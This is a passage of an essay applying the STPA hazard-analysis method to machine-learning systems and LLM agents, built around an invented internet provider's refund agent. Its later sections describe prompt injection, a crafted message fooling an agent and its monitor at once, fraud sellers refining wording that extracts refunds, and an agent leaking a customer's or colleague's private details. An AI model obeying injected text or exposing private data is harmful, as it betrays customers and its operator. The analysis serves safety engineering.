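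It is hard to credit the four classes with the discoveries, because a second look at almost any system will turn up something new, as Ladkin observed of published examples. The analysts in the trials might have found overlooked scenarios even if they had spent the extra time with the old diagram. A better test would give two similar teams the same system and the same number of hours, assign one procedure to each team, and have outsiders count the valid scenarios. Supporting the claim about repeatability would require measuring agreement between analysts, and Thomas's summary gives no figures for this.

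Thomas and colleagues report that one analysis at Google took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design the company had already approved. That is an impressive result, but the comparison is between the whole of STPA and Google's usual process, so it can't show how much the four classes contributed.

The trials are stronger evidence about the earlier analyses than about the new procedure. If a new search keeps finding real causes, the earlier searches were incomplete. Thomas doesn't specify the earlier method in every case. Some of the flaws had escaped aircraft certification or nuclear plant licensing, so they are evidence about the standard methods more than about STPA. Where the earlier analysis was an STPA, though, the analysts had missed causes even though its four types of unsafe control action are complete. The discoveries also don't show that the new procedure finds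 every cause. To support that claim, a fresh team would have to search the same systems again and find no more causes.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project in which a talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. The auditors scored the work against SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA published in March 2025, after the work had begun. Of 70 items, 57 scored zero, meaning "not addressed", and none received full marks. The team had no experienced facilitator and no formal training in the method.

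Thomas and Young blame incorrect and incomplete execution, and given those scores, they are probably right. But if the method is credited whenever a project finds flaws and the team is blamed whenever it doesn't, no result can count against the method. Auditors could reduce this problem by scoring the successful projects against the same 70 items.

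## What a control structure can leave out

The four types of unsafe control action and the four classes of loss scenario both apply to whatever the analyst drew in step two. If the drawing omits something, a later step may bring it to light, or the team may finish without noticing. Much depends on what is missing. The analysis of the invented internet provider, for example, has at least five gaps:

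| What is missing | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The monitor sees that the agent issued a refund, but not whether the customer was due one | Asking what the monitor must know to do its job |
| A control action | Nobody on the diagram can recover a wrong payment | Asking who enforces each safety constraint |
| A controller | Phone staff also issue refunds, through the older billing program | Asking why an account record is wrong |
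| A hazard | The agent's advice injures a customer | Thinking of an unsafe action that fits no listed hazard |
| An effect that follows no control path | The agent and the monitor run on the same language model and misread the same message | Knowing how the company built them |

### Working back from responsibilities

Leveson and Thomas let analysts begin with an incomplete control structure, as long as it has at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. They expect the analysis to expose missing parts during design. If the design already exists, they see no reason to leave out high-level information on purpose.

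Analysts find many of the missing parts by working back from each controller's responsibilities to the information it needs, as they did with the provider's reviewer. The monitor must stop a run of wrong refunds, so it needs a way to tell which refunds are wrong, but its log records only that the agent issued them.

Step four gives analysts another chance to find missing feedback, because the handbook lists feedback that does not exist among the reasons a process model can be wrong. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, also has analysts consider missing feedback loops in this step. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) provides some evidence that this works. It describes a comparison in which separate expert teams analysed the same fertiliser plant with HAZOP and with STPA. The HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing feedback or missing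 safety functions, and the STPA team filled those gaps.

Missing control actions can turn up in the same way. One of the provider's constraints is that the company must recover wrong payments. The reviewer can reject a refund and the monitor can suspend the agent, but nobody on the diagram can recover a payment once it has been made, so the provider has to give someone that power.

Ladkin (2016) writes in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* that any decent method of hazard analysis comes with a test of relative completeness, usually an informal one. Tracing responsibilities is one such test. It checks that somebody enforces each constraint and has the commands and information to do so. This can reveal what the system is missing, but it is much worse at finding abilities that the system has and doesn't need.

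The tool that issues refunds might also let the agent change the bank account that receives them. No constraint calls for this ability, so an analyst working from responsibilities would miss it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) gives the example of a researcher who becomes secretly convinced that a model is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it. If connecting the model to the internet is not part of the researcher's job, an analyst who derives the researcher's control actions from the job description would leave that action out.

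### Controllers nobody drew

*STPA Tutorial, Part 2* (Zurich University of Applied Sciences, 2016) claims that it is hard to miss anything with STPA, because an entity that analysts leave off the control structure "will show up in the Control-Loops".

The provider's phone staff are some evidence for this claim. They were not among the five controllers in the original table, and the analyst found them only in step four, as the source of the wrong account record. The analyst should then add them to the diagram and examine their control actions, since they can also pay the wrong customer.

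They showed up because they had changed something the agent reads. Suppose an analytics team sends customer chat transcripts to a contractor who has no right to see them. This causes H-3, the leak of customer information, without any of the five controllers doing anything unsafe. An analyst working through the table has no reason to ask about the analytics team, because no row concerns the transcripts. Going back to H-3 and asking who else holds customer information might reveal the team's role, but only if someone involved in the analysis knows the answer. Outsiders who draw an AI company's control structure from its published safety framework face the same difficulty, since the framework may not name everyone who can act.

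### Links with the wrong label

Analysts can also draw a link but mislabel it. For example, a high-temperature signal may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but Leveson and Thomas still count the signal as feedback.

They think such mistakes seldom matter because a later step can find what an earlier one misses. For example, if an analyst labels a control action as feedback, step three will skip it, since only control actions get a row in the table. But step four examines missing and delayed feedback, and it will find the same scenarios.

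The provider's agent is a test case for this argument because "escalates" is hard to classify as either a control action or feedback. Both labels lead the analyst to the same problem. If "escalates" is a control action, step three produces the entry "the agent does not escalate when the company owes the customer $300". If it is feedback, step three produces "the reviewer does not approve a refund when the company owes the customer $300". In step four the analyst looks for causes, and one possible cause is that the agent never escalated the case.

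The opposite mistake, treating information as a control action, can also be harmless. In a guide to STPA, the Finnish research centre VTT analyses a driverless machine that receives data about its surroundings from a traffic control system. VTT treats sending the data as a control action, although it is arguably just information. Its row in the table of unsafe control actions still contains sensible entries, such as the system sending the data too late for the machine to adjust.

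The argument assumes that whoever receives feedback has a control action that depends on it, because in step four analysts examine feedback as a possible cause of someone's unsafe control action. Suppose a customer tells the agent that she has received a stranger's bill, and the agent fails to escalate this. If escalation is modeled as feedback, the analyst will look for its effect on the reviewer's decisions. But the reviewer can only approve or reject refunds, and neither decision depends on a privacy complaint. The analyst might still notice the problem in the drawing of the control structure. Leveson and Thomas point out that these drawings sometimes show feedback going to someone who can do nothing about it.

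None of this helps with a link that nobody drew. A mislabelled link will still be examined, because either label puts it on a list that the analyst works through later, but a missing link is on neither list. Step four does include prompts about commands from other controllers. If an old test console can still order refunds, an analyst who asks what else could order a payment may discover it. But if the engineer who answers has forgotten the console, the prompt won't reveal it, and nobody can recall a link that first appears after the analysis is over.

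### Effects that follow no control path

Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire spreads, because it shows commands and information instead. They consider these more useful for finding flaws in design, software and human decisions.

According to Leveson, one cause of the explosion at the Texas City refinery was that trailers were placed too close to a unit that handled highly hazardous material. A control structure diagram can show who supervised the unit and who managed the people in the trailers without showing that the trailers were close to the unit.

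In Nancy Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, three containment valves could not be operated remotely, and the fire was too intense for anyone to reach them immediately. A control structure diagram would show an arrow from the operators to the valves, but not the fire. The explosion began with a reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst pellets in the reactor. Everyone believed this reaction was impossible because scientists had once shown that the two did not react, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

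Leveson would reply that these are all problems of control. Somebody chose where to put the trailers, and somebody should have tested the new catalyst, so those people and their decisions belong in the control structure. She is right, and STAMP is useful for explaining such accidents afterwards. But an investigator already knows that the trailers were too close, while an analyst working beforehand has to think of the distance before adding a controller responsible for it. Step four includes a prompt about outside disturbances, which is why the handbook's brake example includes a wet runway, but that prompt is open-ended, like the lists of causes that end in "Etc."

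Two systems can also interact when neither has authority over the other. In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry in Washington state, the ferry's motion triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. Separate analyses of the cars and the ferries could each have been sound and still missed this interaction.

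AI systems have their own versions of proximity. Four could affect the provider:

- **A common base model.** The monitor uses the same language model as the agent. A cleverly worded message persuades the agent to issue a refund, and the same words in the log persuade the monitor that the refund was proper.
- **Shared training data.** The vendor trains its next model on old conversations, including some in which the agent paid people it should have refused. The new model learns to pay them too.
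- **Shared memory or files.** The agent writes "identity confirmed" in a customer's file after a careless check. Another copy of the agent reads the note a week later and skips the check.
- **Copied outputs.** A customer posts the agent's instructions for resetting a router on a forum, where people with a different router follow them.

Something like the first case has happened on an aircraft. According to Leveson and Thomas, when an aircraft's lithium-ion battery malfunctioned in 2013, valves should have directed the smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves' control system. The smoke protection depended on a unit that the malfunction could disable, much as the monitor depends on the agent's model.

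An automated search of the diagram won't find such effects. Chen and Fleming's program lists every path "permitted by the control structure" and follows one path at a time, though they acknowledge that a fault may reach several components at once. A flaw in a model shared by the agent and the monitor would affect both at once, without passing from one to the other.

Analysts can represent many of these effects if they think of them. The handbook allows sideways arrows for information that is neither a command nor feedback, so the team could draw one for the note in the customer's file. For the rest, the team could take every pair of controllers and ask what both read, write or run on. A structure with *n* controllers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the provider's original five make ten. The team can check that it has discussed all ten pairs, but not that it knows everything each pair shares.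 Even checking every pair wouldn't catch the forum post, because the people who copy the instructions are not on the diagram. Pressure from competitors or a company's culture can also change what people do without anyone giving a command.

### Where the system ends

Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and the analyst decides where it ends. They recommend including the parts the designers have some control over. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also includes the system's boundaries with its environment and other systems in its questions for step one.

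If the provider leaves the vendor outside the control structure, the analysis omits the control action "replaces the model" and its unsafe versions, such as switching to a new model before anyone has tested it on refunds, or failing to replace one with a known flaw. A new model might still come up in step four as an unexplained change in the agent's behaviour, but the analysis would not produce a rule for the vendor, such as giving a week's notice. The provider has some control over the vendor through their contract, so the handbook's advice favours including the vendor.

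Customers are harder to place inside or outside the control structure. If they are outside, the analysis still includes their messages as inputs to the agent but leaves out their decisions. Suppose the agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way. She believes it and misses the deadline for disputing the charge with her bank. An analyst who treats her as a controller would ask what she believes and what she might fail to do as a result, but one who treats her only as a source of messages probably wouldn't.

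There is also a market in refund fraud, where people sell wording that has worked on support agents. The provider has no control over these sellers, so the handbook's rule seems to place them outside the system. The definition of a hazard already allows for worst-case conditions outside the system, and an analyst can still treat a fraudulent message as a bad input. But this leaves out the feedback loop in which sellers try a message, see whether the agent pays, and adjust the wording. Each refusal that comes with a reason helps them improve. The provider can control how much its refusals reveal, but an analyst who treats every fraudulent message as a separate event has little reason to consider this.

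Researchers make this choice in different ways. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues study a system that drives a car on motorways. They place the driving environment inside the controlled process, whereas other authors treat it as an input. One of their reasons is that a car changes its surroundings, for example by sounding its horn or signalling. The same reasoning would place the fraud market inside the controlled process, because the agent's answers change what the sellers do next.

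A smaller system is easier to analyse fully, which gives teams an incentive to draw the boundary narrowly. Yang and colleagues cut the environment down to what the motorway feature strictly needs and say that this allows "a more complete safety analysis". VTT says teams can adjust the scope and boundaries if the control structure would otherwise exhaust their resources, and can skip control actions they judge irrelevant. Both are sensible ways to get work finished, but when a team narrows the boundary, it covers a larger share of the system partly because the system now contains less. Yang and colleagues count 24 control flows in their preliminary results, but they consider only two of their three levels of controller and leave out the one they describe as the most critical for safety.

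Other methods have the same weakness. Jackson (2010), in *how to prevent disasters*, notes that the manufacturer's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, left out software. The manufacturer put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Software errors later contributed to fatal overdoses.

### Starting with a few broad controllers

The best defence of STPA's modelling step is that analysts start with only a few elements. Leveson and Thomas suggest treating two or three pilots as one "flight crew" and dozens of aircraft systems as "automation", then adding detail where it matters. They warn that a long list of hazards makes it harder to see what is missing, and the same is surely true of a long list of parts. A reviewer will notice at once if an aviation diagram leaves out air traffic control, but could easily overlook one missing valve among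 four hundred components.

Top-down work has another advantage when the system is new. *Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B* (2023) describes a procedure in which designers analyse a component as a whole and then introduce sub-systems to deal with the problems they find. In a building with a high-security area, designers might add a card reader because the analysis showed that the door could admit the wrong person. Every part then has a recorded reason for being there, and few go unexamined.

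This defence is strong when reviewers already know what the top level of such a system should look like, as they do for aircraft. It is weaker for AI agents because companies have much less experience deciding which controllers to include. It also depends on the missing item being a separate box. The provider's diagram has one box for the agent and one for the monitor, but doesn't show that both use the same language model. A reviewer could study the five controllers closely and find no technical controller missing.

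Companies also build many agents from existing products, so parts come with abilities that no designer asked for. The refund tool's ability to change a bank account is one example. A short diagram also doesn't help when everyone who reviews it shares the same false belief, as the operators and designers at Moerdijk did about their catalyst.

The team can find some omissions by checking the diagram against records that the team did not produce. The provider could try to trace every refund on last month's bank statement to a controller in the diagram. The phone staff's refunds would have no match, even if everyone at the meeting had forgotten that the older billing program was still running.

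## Machine-learning components as controllers

Even with a complete control structure, an analyst needs to know each controller's process model and decision rule to carry out step four. An engineer can find both in the train doors' code, but in a neural network they would find only a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the outputs scored well on examples or in simulation.

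Thomas's generic model of a controller separates the decision rule, the process model and the interpretation of inputs. In a neural network, the same weights implement all three. If the network gives a bad command, the analyst usually can't tell which of the three went wrong, or when it will go wrong again.

Step three is less affected. "The car does not brake when a pedestrian is in its path" is an unsafe control action whether a programmer wrote the braking rule or a network learned it, because the context comes from the hazards. Continuous outputs are somewhat harder to handle, because the proof that the four types are complete relies on a log that records each command as given or not given, and a car always has some steering angle. The analyst has to define a yes-or-no entry, such as "steers more than five degrees to the left", and justify the five-degree threshold. This problem isn't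 specific to learned controllers, since conventional autopilots have it too.

The greater problem is in step four. A door program responds only to the variables its programmers gave it, which fit on one page. A network that receives camera images can respond to any pattern in them, including patterns nobody has named. The analyst can work out from the hazards when the car needs to brake, but no document lists the conditions in which the network will fail to brake.

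### The network as a single controller

Most analysts have applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components without looking inside those components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, many about vehicles, ships and robots. Fourteen used STPA unmodified, and most of the others combined it with another technique, such as fault trees. Only two modelled any part of development, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component.

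How much this matters depends on the network's role in the control loop. If a network recognises pedestrians and conventional software decides when to brake, the network is part of the feedback, and a missed pedestrian falls into Thomas's class 2. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites a study that used STPA to derive safety requirements for learned perception components like this one.

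An analysis can include very little about a neural network, even when the network itself gives the commands. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, a team led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory examined a hypothetical flight test in which a network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Engineers would train the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it through trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. A filter would check each of the network's commands, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The team began with five losses and six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft.

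The table for the network's commands contains four unsafe control actions. The most serious is a command that would lead to a collision or loss of control, and it has one listed cause, training that does not consider the safety constraints. The matching entry for the filter has nine listed causes, including a faulty position report and a mix-up between knots and feet per second. The filter's tables produce 16 requirements and the network's table five.

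The filter is easier to analyse because engineers can read its rule. At each moment it computes

u_safe = the command u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to ḣᵢ + α(hᵢ) ≥ 0 for every limit i

Here u_des is the network's command and u_safe is the command that the filter passes on. The margin hᵢ measures how far the aircraft is from breaking limit i, ḣᵢ is the rate at which command u would change that margin, and α is a function that starts at zero and rises with the margin. The filter therefore passes on the command closest to the network's that doesn't shrink any margin too quickly. If α(h) is h/2 per second, an aircraft with 100 feet of margin may lose at most 50 feet of it per second. With 10 feet left, it may lose at most 5 feet per second, and with none left, the margin may not shrink.

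The filter restores much of STPA's coverage for any hazard that engineers can write as a limit, such as a collision or leaving the test range. The analyst can ask the usual step-four questions about the filter and largely ignore how the network computes its output. But the filter did not cover the lead aircraft's jet wash, which can make the wingman lose control. The Air Force team relied on penalties during training and on the safety pilot for that hazard. The network, the filter and the pilot's instruments also all use the same position reports, so a bad sensor could introduce errors into all three, though the pilot can look out of the window.

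*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a similar idea to software products that contain learned models. Its controllers are the technical safeguards and human oversight around the model. An output check suppressing correct answers is one example of an unsafe control action.

### Testing a learned policy in pieces

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) keep the network as the controller and change the method instead. They train a simulated drone to deliver a package through a forest. They follow ordinary STPA in the early steps, identifying four losses and three hazards. One hazard is that the drone violates its minimum separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles.

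The network maps sensor readings directly to actions, so it has no internal parts to draw in a control structure. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They get these phases from the timing of successful flights, but also suggest asking experts or grouping situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar. They train one network on the whole mission for 20 million time steps, then test it on each phase separately.

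The published results concern obstacle avoidance, which Senczyszyn and colleagues treat as a single control action with one unsafe version in each of the handbook's four columns. In one, the drone fails to avoid an obstacle, and in another it swerves when nothing is there. But the drone has no "avoid obstacle" command. The analysts use that name for a long series of small movements, and they have to judge when the drone has done enough to count as avoiding an obstacle.

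They find the causes by experiment rather than by studying the control structure. In one set of simulations, the drone had to pass an obstacle in increasing wind:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees in a cluster and no wind, the success rate was 90 per cent. With one tree and no wind, every flight succeeded, but the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the minimum separation. By the study's own definitions, that is a hazard even if the drone reaches its target. Senczyszyn and colleagues still conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion does not seem to follow from the results. They planned further training with stronger wind and a penalty for close passes, but they leave the results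 for later work.

The samples are also small, at 20 flights per scenario. A drone that fails on 14 per cent of flights would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 20.

More testing would help, but it wouldn't amount to the kind of coverage that a finished grid gives. The framework lists eight disturbances:

- sensor noise, a blocked view and delayed readings
- slow or noisy actuators
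- wind, fog and moving obstacles

Testing five levels of each in every combination would take 5⁸ = 390,625 scenarios, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 per scenario. A simulator could run a well-chosen sample, and Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on critical regions. But even the full grid would leave out any condition nobody had listed, such as branches too thin for the drone's laser sensor to detect, just as the door table did without its "emergency" variable. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every loss scenario.

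The experiments show that the drone often corrects too weakly or too strongly in wind, which is enough to set a wind limit and choose further training. But they don't identify what the network learned that causes these errors, and the same errors might occur on a calm day for a different reason.

### Looking inside the network

Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure down to the layers of a neural network. They apply it to a car's emergency braking system. With ordinary STPA, they find that the learned component might not provide the correct braking signal. By analyzing the layers, they identify two more unsafe control actions. In one, a layer that scans its input through a sliding window uses a window that is too large, or moves it in steps that are too big, and so passes on too little detail. In the other, the network misjudges the future reward of its best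 action.

These look more like causes than control actions, since the size of a window is a design choice that stays fixed while the car drives. They are also very general. The causes proposed for the misjudged reward include poor generalisation and too little feedback during training, and the remedies include more varied training data. That advice would suit almost any network and doesn't identify a kind of road or obstacle for which the brakes would fail. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA as "partial" at finding hazards, but they are judging their own example. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and harder to use.

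*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides a motorway-driving system into larger modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Explicit interfaces connect these modules, so an analyst can ask ordinary questions about them, such as what happens if information arrives too slowly and a prediction is out of date. This works only because the designers kept the interfaces, which a single network running from camera to steering wheel does not have.

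### The training pipeline as the controlled process

An analyst can also include the people who produce the network in the control structure, with data teams, developers and evaluators as controllers and the dataset, the training run and the tests as the processes they control. STPA suits this part of the system well because an analyst can ask a data team what it believed and how it decided.

Kou and colleagues follow the driving system through five stages and list 14 representative unsafe control actions. Eleven occur before deployment:

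| Stage | Unsafe control actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 2 | Developers leave out traffic that weaves at motorway ramps |
| Preparing data | 3 | The map lacks some temporary speed limits at roadworks |
| Training | 4 | Developers favour fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too generously |
| Deployment | 3 | The car does not ask the driver to take over when it should |

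Kou and colleagues conclude that an analysis of operation alone would have missed most of the 14 problems. That is true almost by definition, because such an analysis doesn't list training decisions as control actions. An analyst could still find some of them in step four by asking why the car mispredicts a lane change. Kou and colleagues did not have a second team try this, and they did not test whether any of the 14 occurs in a real project.

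Training also determines behaviour less predictably than an ordinary command does. A door controller's "open" command opens the doors, but nobody can deduce from a dataset what a network will do. The network may handle weaving traffic that was absent from its training data, or fail at a merge that appeared there thousands of times. Almost any decision about data could lead to a hazard in the worst case, so there is no clear point at which a list of such decisions would be complete.

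Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's *From Silos to Systems* covers the pipeline in more depth, with three case studies and three separate scopes for each. The cases are a sepsis alarm for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning, and a text-to-image model that a film-maker uses for storyboards. In the text-to-image study, the analysts identified 22 unsafe control actions for data processing, 16 for combining the model with its safety filters, and 9 for the film-maker's use of the product. These totals depend on what the analysts chose to examine. For data processing, they looked at four of the six control actions in their diagram.

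In the insulin study, analysing the pipeline as well as the pump in operation produced more specific causes of unsafe control. For the pump in operation, the analysts found 17 unsafe control actions and seven broad causes. Two of the causes concerned the learned rule (poor design or training, and a badly designed reward), and the other five concerned equipment such as the glucose sensor and the pump. At the design stage, the analysts found, for example, that the reward might favour a quick drop in glucose over the patient's long-term health, or that the simulated patients might not represent some groups of real ones.

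Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that STPA's third step needed little change. They changed other parts more, such as by counting loss of creativity and privacy among the losses and letting a component be a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another. They also drew their boundaries around processes instead of the model, because developers reported little insight into or control over what a model had learned. For the text-to-image system, this meant analysing the training data, the filters and the film-maker's prompts. This approach is sensible because people can act on all three, but it leaves the model's own decision rule unexamined.

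### Three views of a sepsis alarm

The sepsis study allows the closest comparison between analysing a model in use and analysing how people make it. A Dutch hospital is developing a model to predict late-onset sepsis, an infection that strikes after the first week of life, before doctors suspect it. The analysts examined its data, its development and its clinical use:

| View | Controllers | Unsafe control actions | A problem it brings out |
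|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Data teams and the hospital's database manager | 9 | The data include entries that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis |
| Model development | Data scientists | 12 | Developers tune the model for overall accuracy at the expense of early detection |
| Clinical use | The doctor and the alarm system | 12 | The system raises so many alarms that doctors start to ignore them |

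In the clinical view, an alarm that comes too late is an unsafe control action. An analyst can correctly explain the delay by saying that the model's decision rule is wrong, but that explanation gives the developers nothing to fix.

In the data view, a sepsis alarm may come late because of what the model learned from its training records. Suppose the records show when a doctor ordered a blood test for sepsis. Doctors order the test when they are already worried, so the model could learn to treat the order as a warning sign. It would score well on past records, which contain the same clue, but in use it would raise the alarm only after the doctor became suspicious. The data team can prevent this by removing everything that follows from a doctor's suspicion.

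The data view can't show that doctors have stopped listening to the alarm. A model trained on perfect data could still cause a late diagnosis if it interrupts them too often. The dataset also doesn't show whether the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, so the analysts drew two versions of the clinical diagram. The alarm sits below the doctor if its use is optional and above the doctor if it is compulsory.

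The sepsis model is easy to inspect because it is a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A doctor who read the weights might notice a large one beside "blood test ordered". The same clue would be much harder to find in a deep network.

The hospital was running the model in shadow mode, meaning it made predictions that clinicians did not use for diagnosis. The team can collect the cases in which the model was late and look for what the babies' records have in common. This can reveal a condition that no one thought to put in a table, if it occurs at that hospital during the trial.

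## LLM agents and action sets that cannot be listed

An analyst can usually list a neural network's commands, even when nobody can read its decision rule. A sepsis alarm, for example, either sounds or stays silent. An LLM agent's commands are much harder to list. "Messages customers" is a single entry in the support agent's row of the control structure, but it covers every text the agent could send. Similarly, a coding agent's "run a command" covers every program its computer can run.

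The proof that the four types of unsafe control action are complete still holds for an LLM agent, because the agent either sends a given text or doesn't. But the table is hard to fill in because it grows in proportion to the number of commands. If every text counts as a separate command, messages of exactly twenty words from a vocabulary of 1,000 words make 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ commands. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to judge.

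### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An agent also chains its actions. With ten tools and five steps, it can call the tools in 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences, ignoring parameters. If each tool takes one parameter with 20 possible values, there are 200 possible calls at each step and 200⁵ = 320 billion sequences. Some agents can also start other agents, which adds controllers as well as actions.

A sequence of tool calls can do harm even when each tool is harmless on its own. The support agent is allowed to look up a neighbour's account to check whether an outage affects the whole street, and to message a customer about the outage. By combining the two, it can send the customer the neighbour's details (H-3), which it could not do with either tool alone. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for governing agents, cites a benchmark in which work over several turns and several tool servers revealed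 risks that isolated tests had missed.

STPA can express such combinations, because Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* allows the context of an unsafe control action to include previous actions and their parameters. But if the analyst treats every possible history as a separate context, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 histories before the fifth step. The analyst must judge ten tools after each, which again makes 100,000 cases.

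The analyst can avoid listing every possible history by summarising it. Suppose all that matters for H-3 is whether the agent has read anyone else's account during the conversation. That variable has two values, so there are 2 × 10 = 20 combinations of history and next tool, however long the conversation runs. The analyst still has to know which fact about the history matters, and this may differ between hazards; for a duplicate refund, it is what the company has already paid.

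### How finely to divide an action

The analyst also chooses how broadly to define each action. Here are three versions of the same problem with the support agent:

| Level | Unsafe control action | What the designer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | The agent sends a customer the wrong message | Very little |
| Middle | The agent sends a message that contains another customer's details [H-3] | Check every message for one property |
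| Fine | The agent tells a customer that the family at number 12 has an unpaid bill [H-3] | Run one test out of an endless supply |

If an LLM agent's control action is described only as "send a message", STPA's four types of unsafe control action cover every case. The agent can fail to send a message, send the wrong one, or send one at the wrong time. The fourth type, wrong duration, doesn't apply. But "sends the wrong message" is so broad that it gives a designer almost no guidance.

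Leveson and Thomas warn against labels as vague as "Commands", but they advise analysts to start with broad actions, such as an aircraft's climb, and refine them later into commands for pitch and thrust. In a cockpit, this refinement ends at the latest with the individual buttons, switches and levers. It has no natural end for an LLM agent's messages, because the analyst can always divide "wrong advice about routers" further by router model, fault and wording.

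Even when software generates a fine-grained list, the result can be too long for people to review. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used an automated STPA tool to generate safety requirements for a medical-records assistant and got 5,138 candidates. They kept a random 4 per cent, merged similar entries, sampled again and ended with 38 rules. That was reasonable for building a plausible set of rules for an experiment, but a hospital relying on the analysis could hardly discard 96 per cent of it at random.

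The middle level is the most useful because the analyst can take the divisions from the hazards. Every message either contains another customer's details or doesn't, so this one property sorts all 10⁶⁰ messages into two groups. Three such properties make eight groups, so the table is finite again. But the table doesn't show which group a particular message belongs to. A sensor can detect whether a train is moving, but someone or something has to read "your neighbour has the same trouble with her bill" and decide whether it reveals too much. The analyst has replaced an endless list with a recognition problem, which engineers can at least test.

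Some analysts avoid listing the agent's actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats the AI as part of the controlled process and a human as the controller. The list of human actions is short and includes updating the AI's instructions, adding safeguards and shutting it down. The analysis covers the AI's conduct in step four, as a case of a controlled process not doing what its controller ordered. Carlucci and colleagues also treat the deployed AI as the controlled process, at a "deliberately high level of abstraction". Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, argue more generally for making the surrounding system safe instead of relying on the alignment of each agent.

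This suits a study of oversight but is less useful to the internet provider, which needs a row for refunds because it must decide when its agent may issue one.

### Feedback that works as a command

In the provider's diagram, a customer's email is feedback that travels up to the agent, and the customer has no authority to give the agent orders. Conventional machines keep feedback and commands separate. A wheel-speed sensor on an aircraft can cause the brake controller to err by sending it a wrong number, but the sensor cannot send an instruction.

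A language model receives the company's policy, the account record and the customer's email as one body of text. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. An email worded as an instruction can therefore change what the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The review cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which prompt injection succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. Training models to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk but does not remove it.

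Several of STPA's step-four prompts could lead an analyst to this problem. Leveson and Thomas include the possibility that a controller takes feedback "to represent something else", and for security they ask how an adversary might inject or tamper with feedback. But an analyst who thinks of the email as feedback will naturally ask whether it is missing, late or false, and Thomas and colleagues list causes of this kind for class 2, where the feedback doesn't adequately indicate the context. These questions can miss the problem, because a prompt, intact and truthful email can still steer the agent.

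The scenario classes still cover an unsafe payment prompted by a misleading email. If the account record correctly shows that the company owes nothing, but the email leads the agent to pay anyway, the scenario belongs to class 1, an unsafe decision despite a correct input. The prompt about how the controller interprets its inputs is the most likely to expose it. If the agent has only the email to go on, the scenario belongs to class 2.

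The older procedure has a heading for unsafe commands from another controller, but Leveson and Thomas note that the analyst has already dealt with these by examining that controller. The customer isn't a controller on the provider's diagram, so nobody has examined the customer's "commands". STPA has a place to record this problem, but the analyst must already know that an agent may follow instructions in the text it reads.

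*Who Analyses the Analyser?* offers a way to address the problem earlier, in step three. The paper applies STPA to its own tool, in which language models perform STPA, and one hazard it identifies is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Its list of control actions includes taking in an outside description, so reading has its own row. The provider could likewise add "reads a customer's message" to the agent's actions and ask when reading is unsafe. One answer is "while the agent can issue refunds without a check", which suggests requiring a check on refunds.

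Prompt injection was well known by 2026, so the tool's analysis is weak evidence that STPA would have revealed the problem to someone who had never heard of it. When two strong language models analysed the tool's design, their output matched all eight of the tool's governance principles, including one on prompt injection. The output of a weaker pair matched three, which suggests that the results depend heavily on what the analyst already knows.

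### From hazards to rules on tools

Ordinary software can enforce rules against some of these hazards. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in an email to a colleague.

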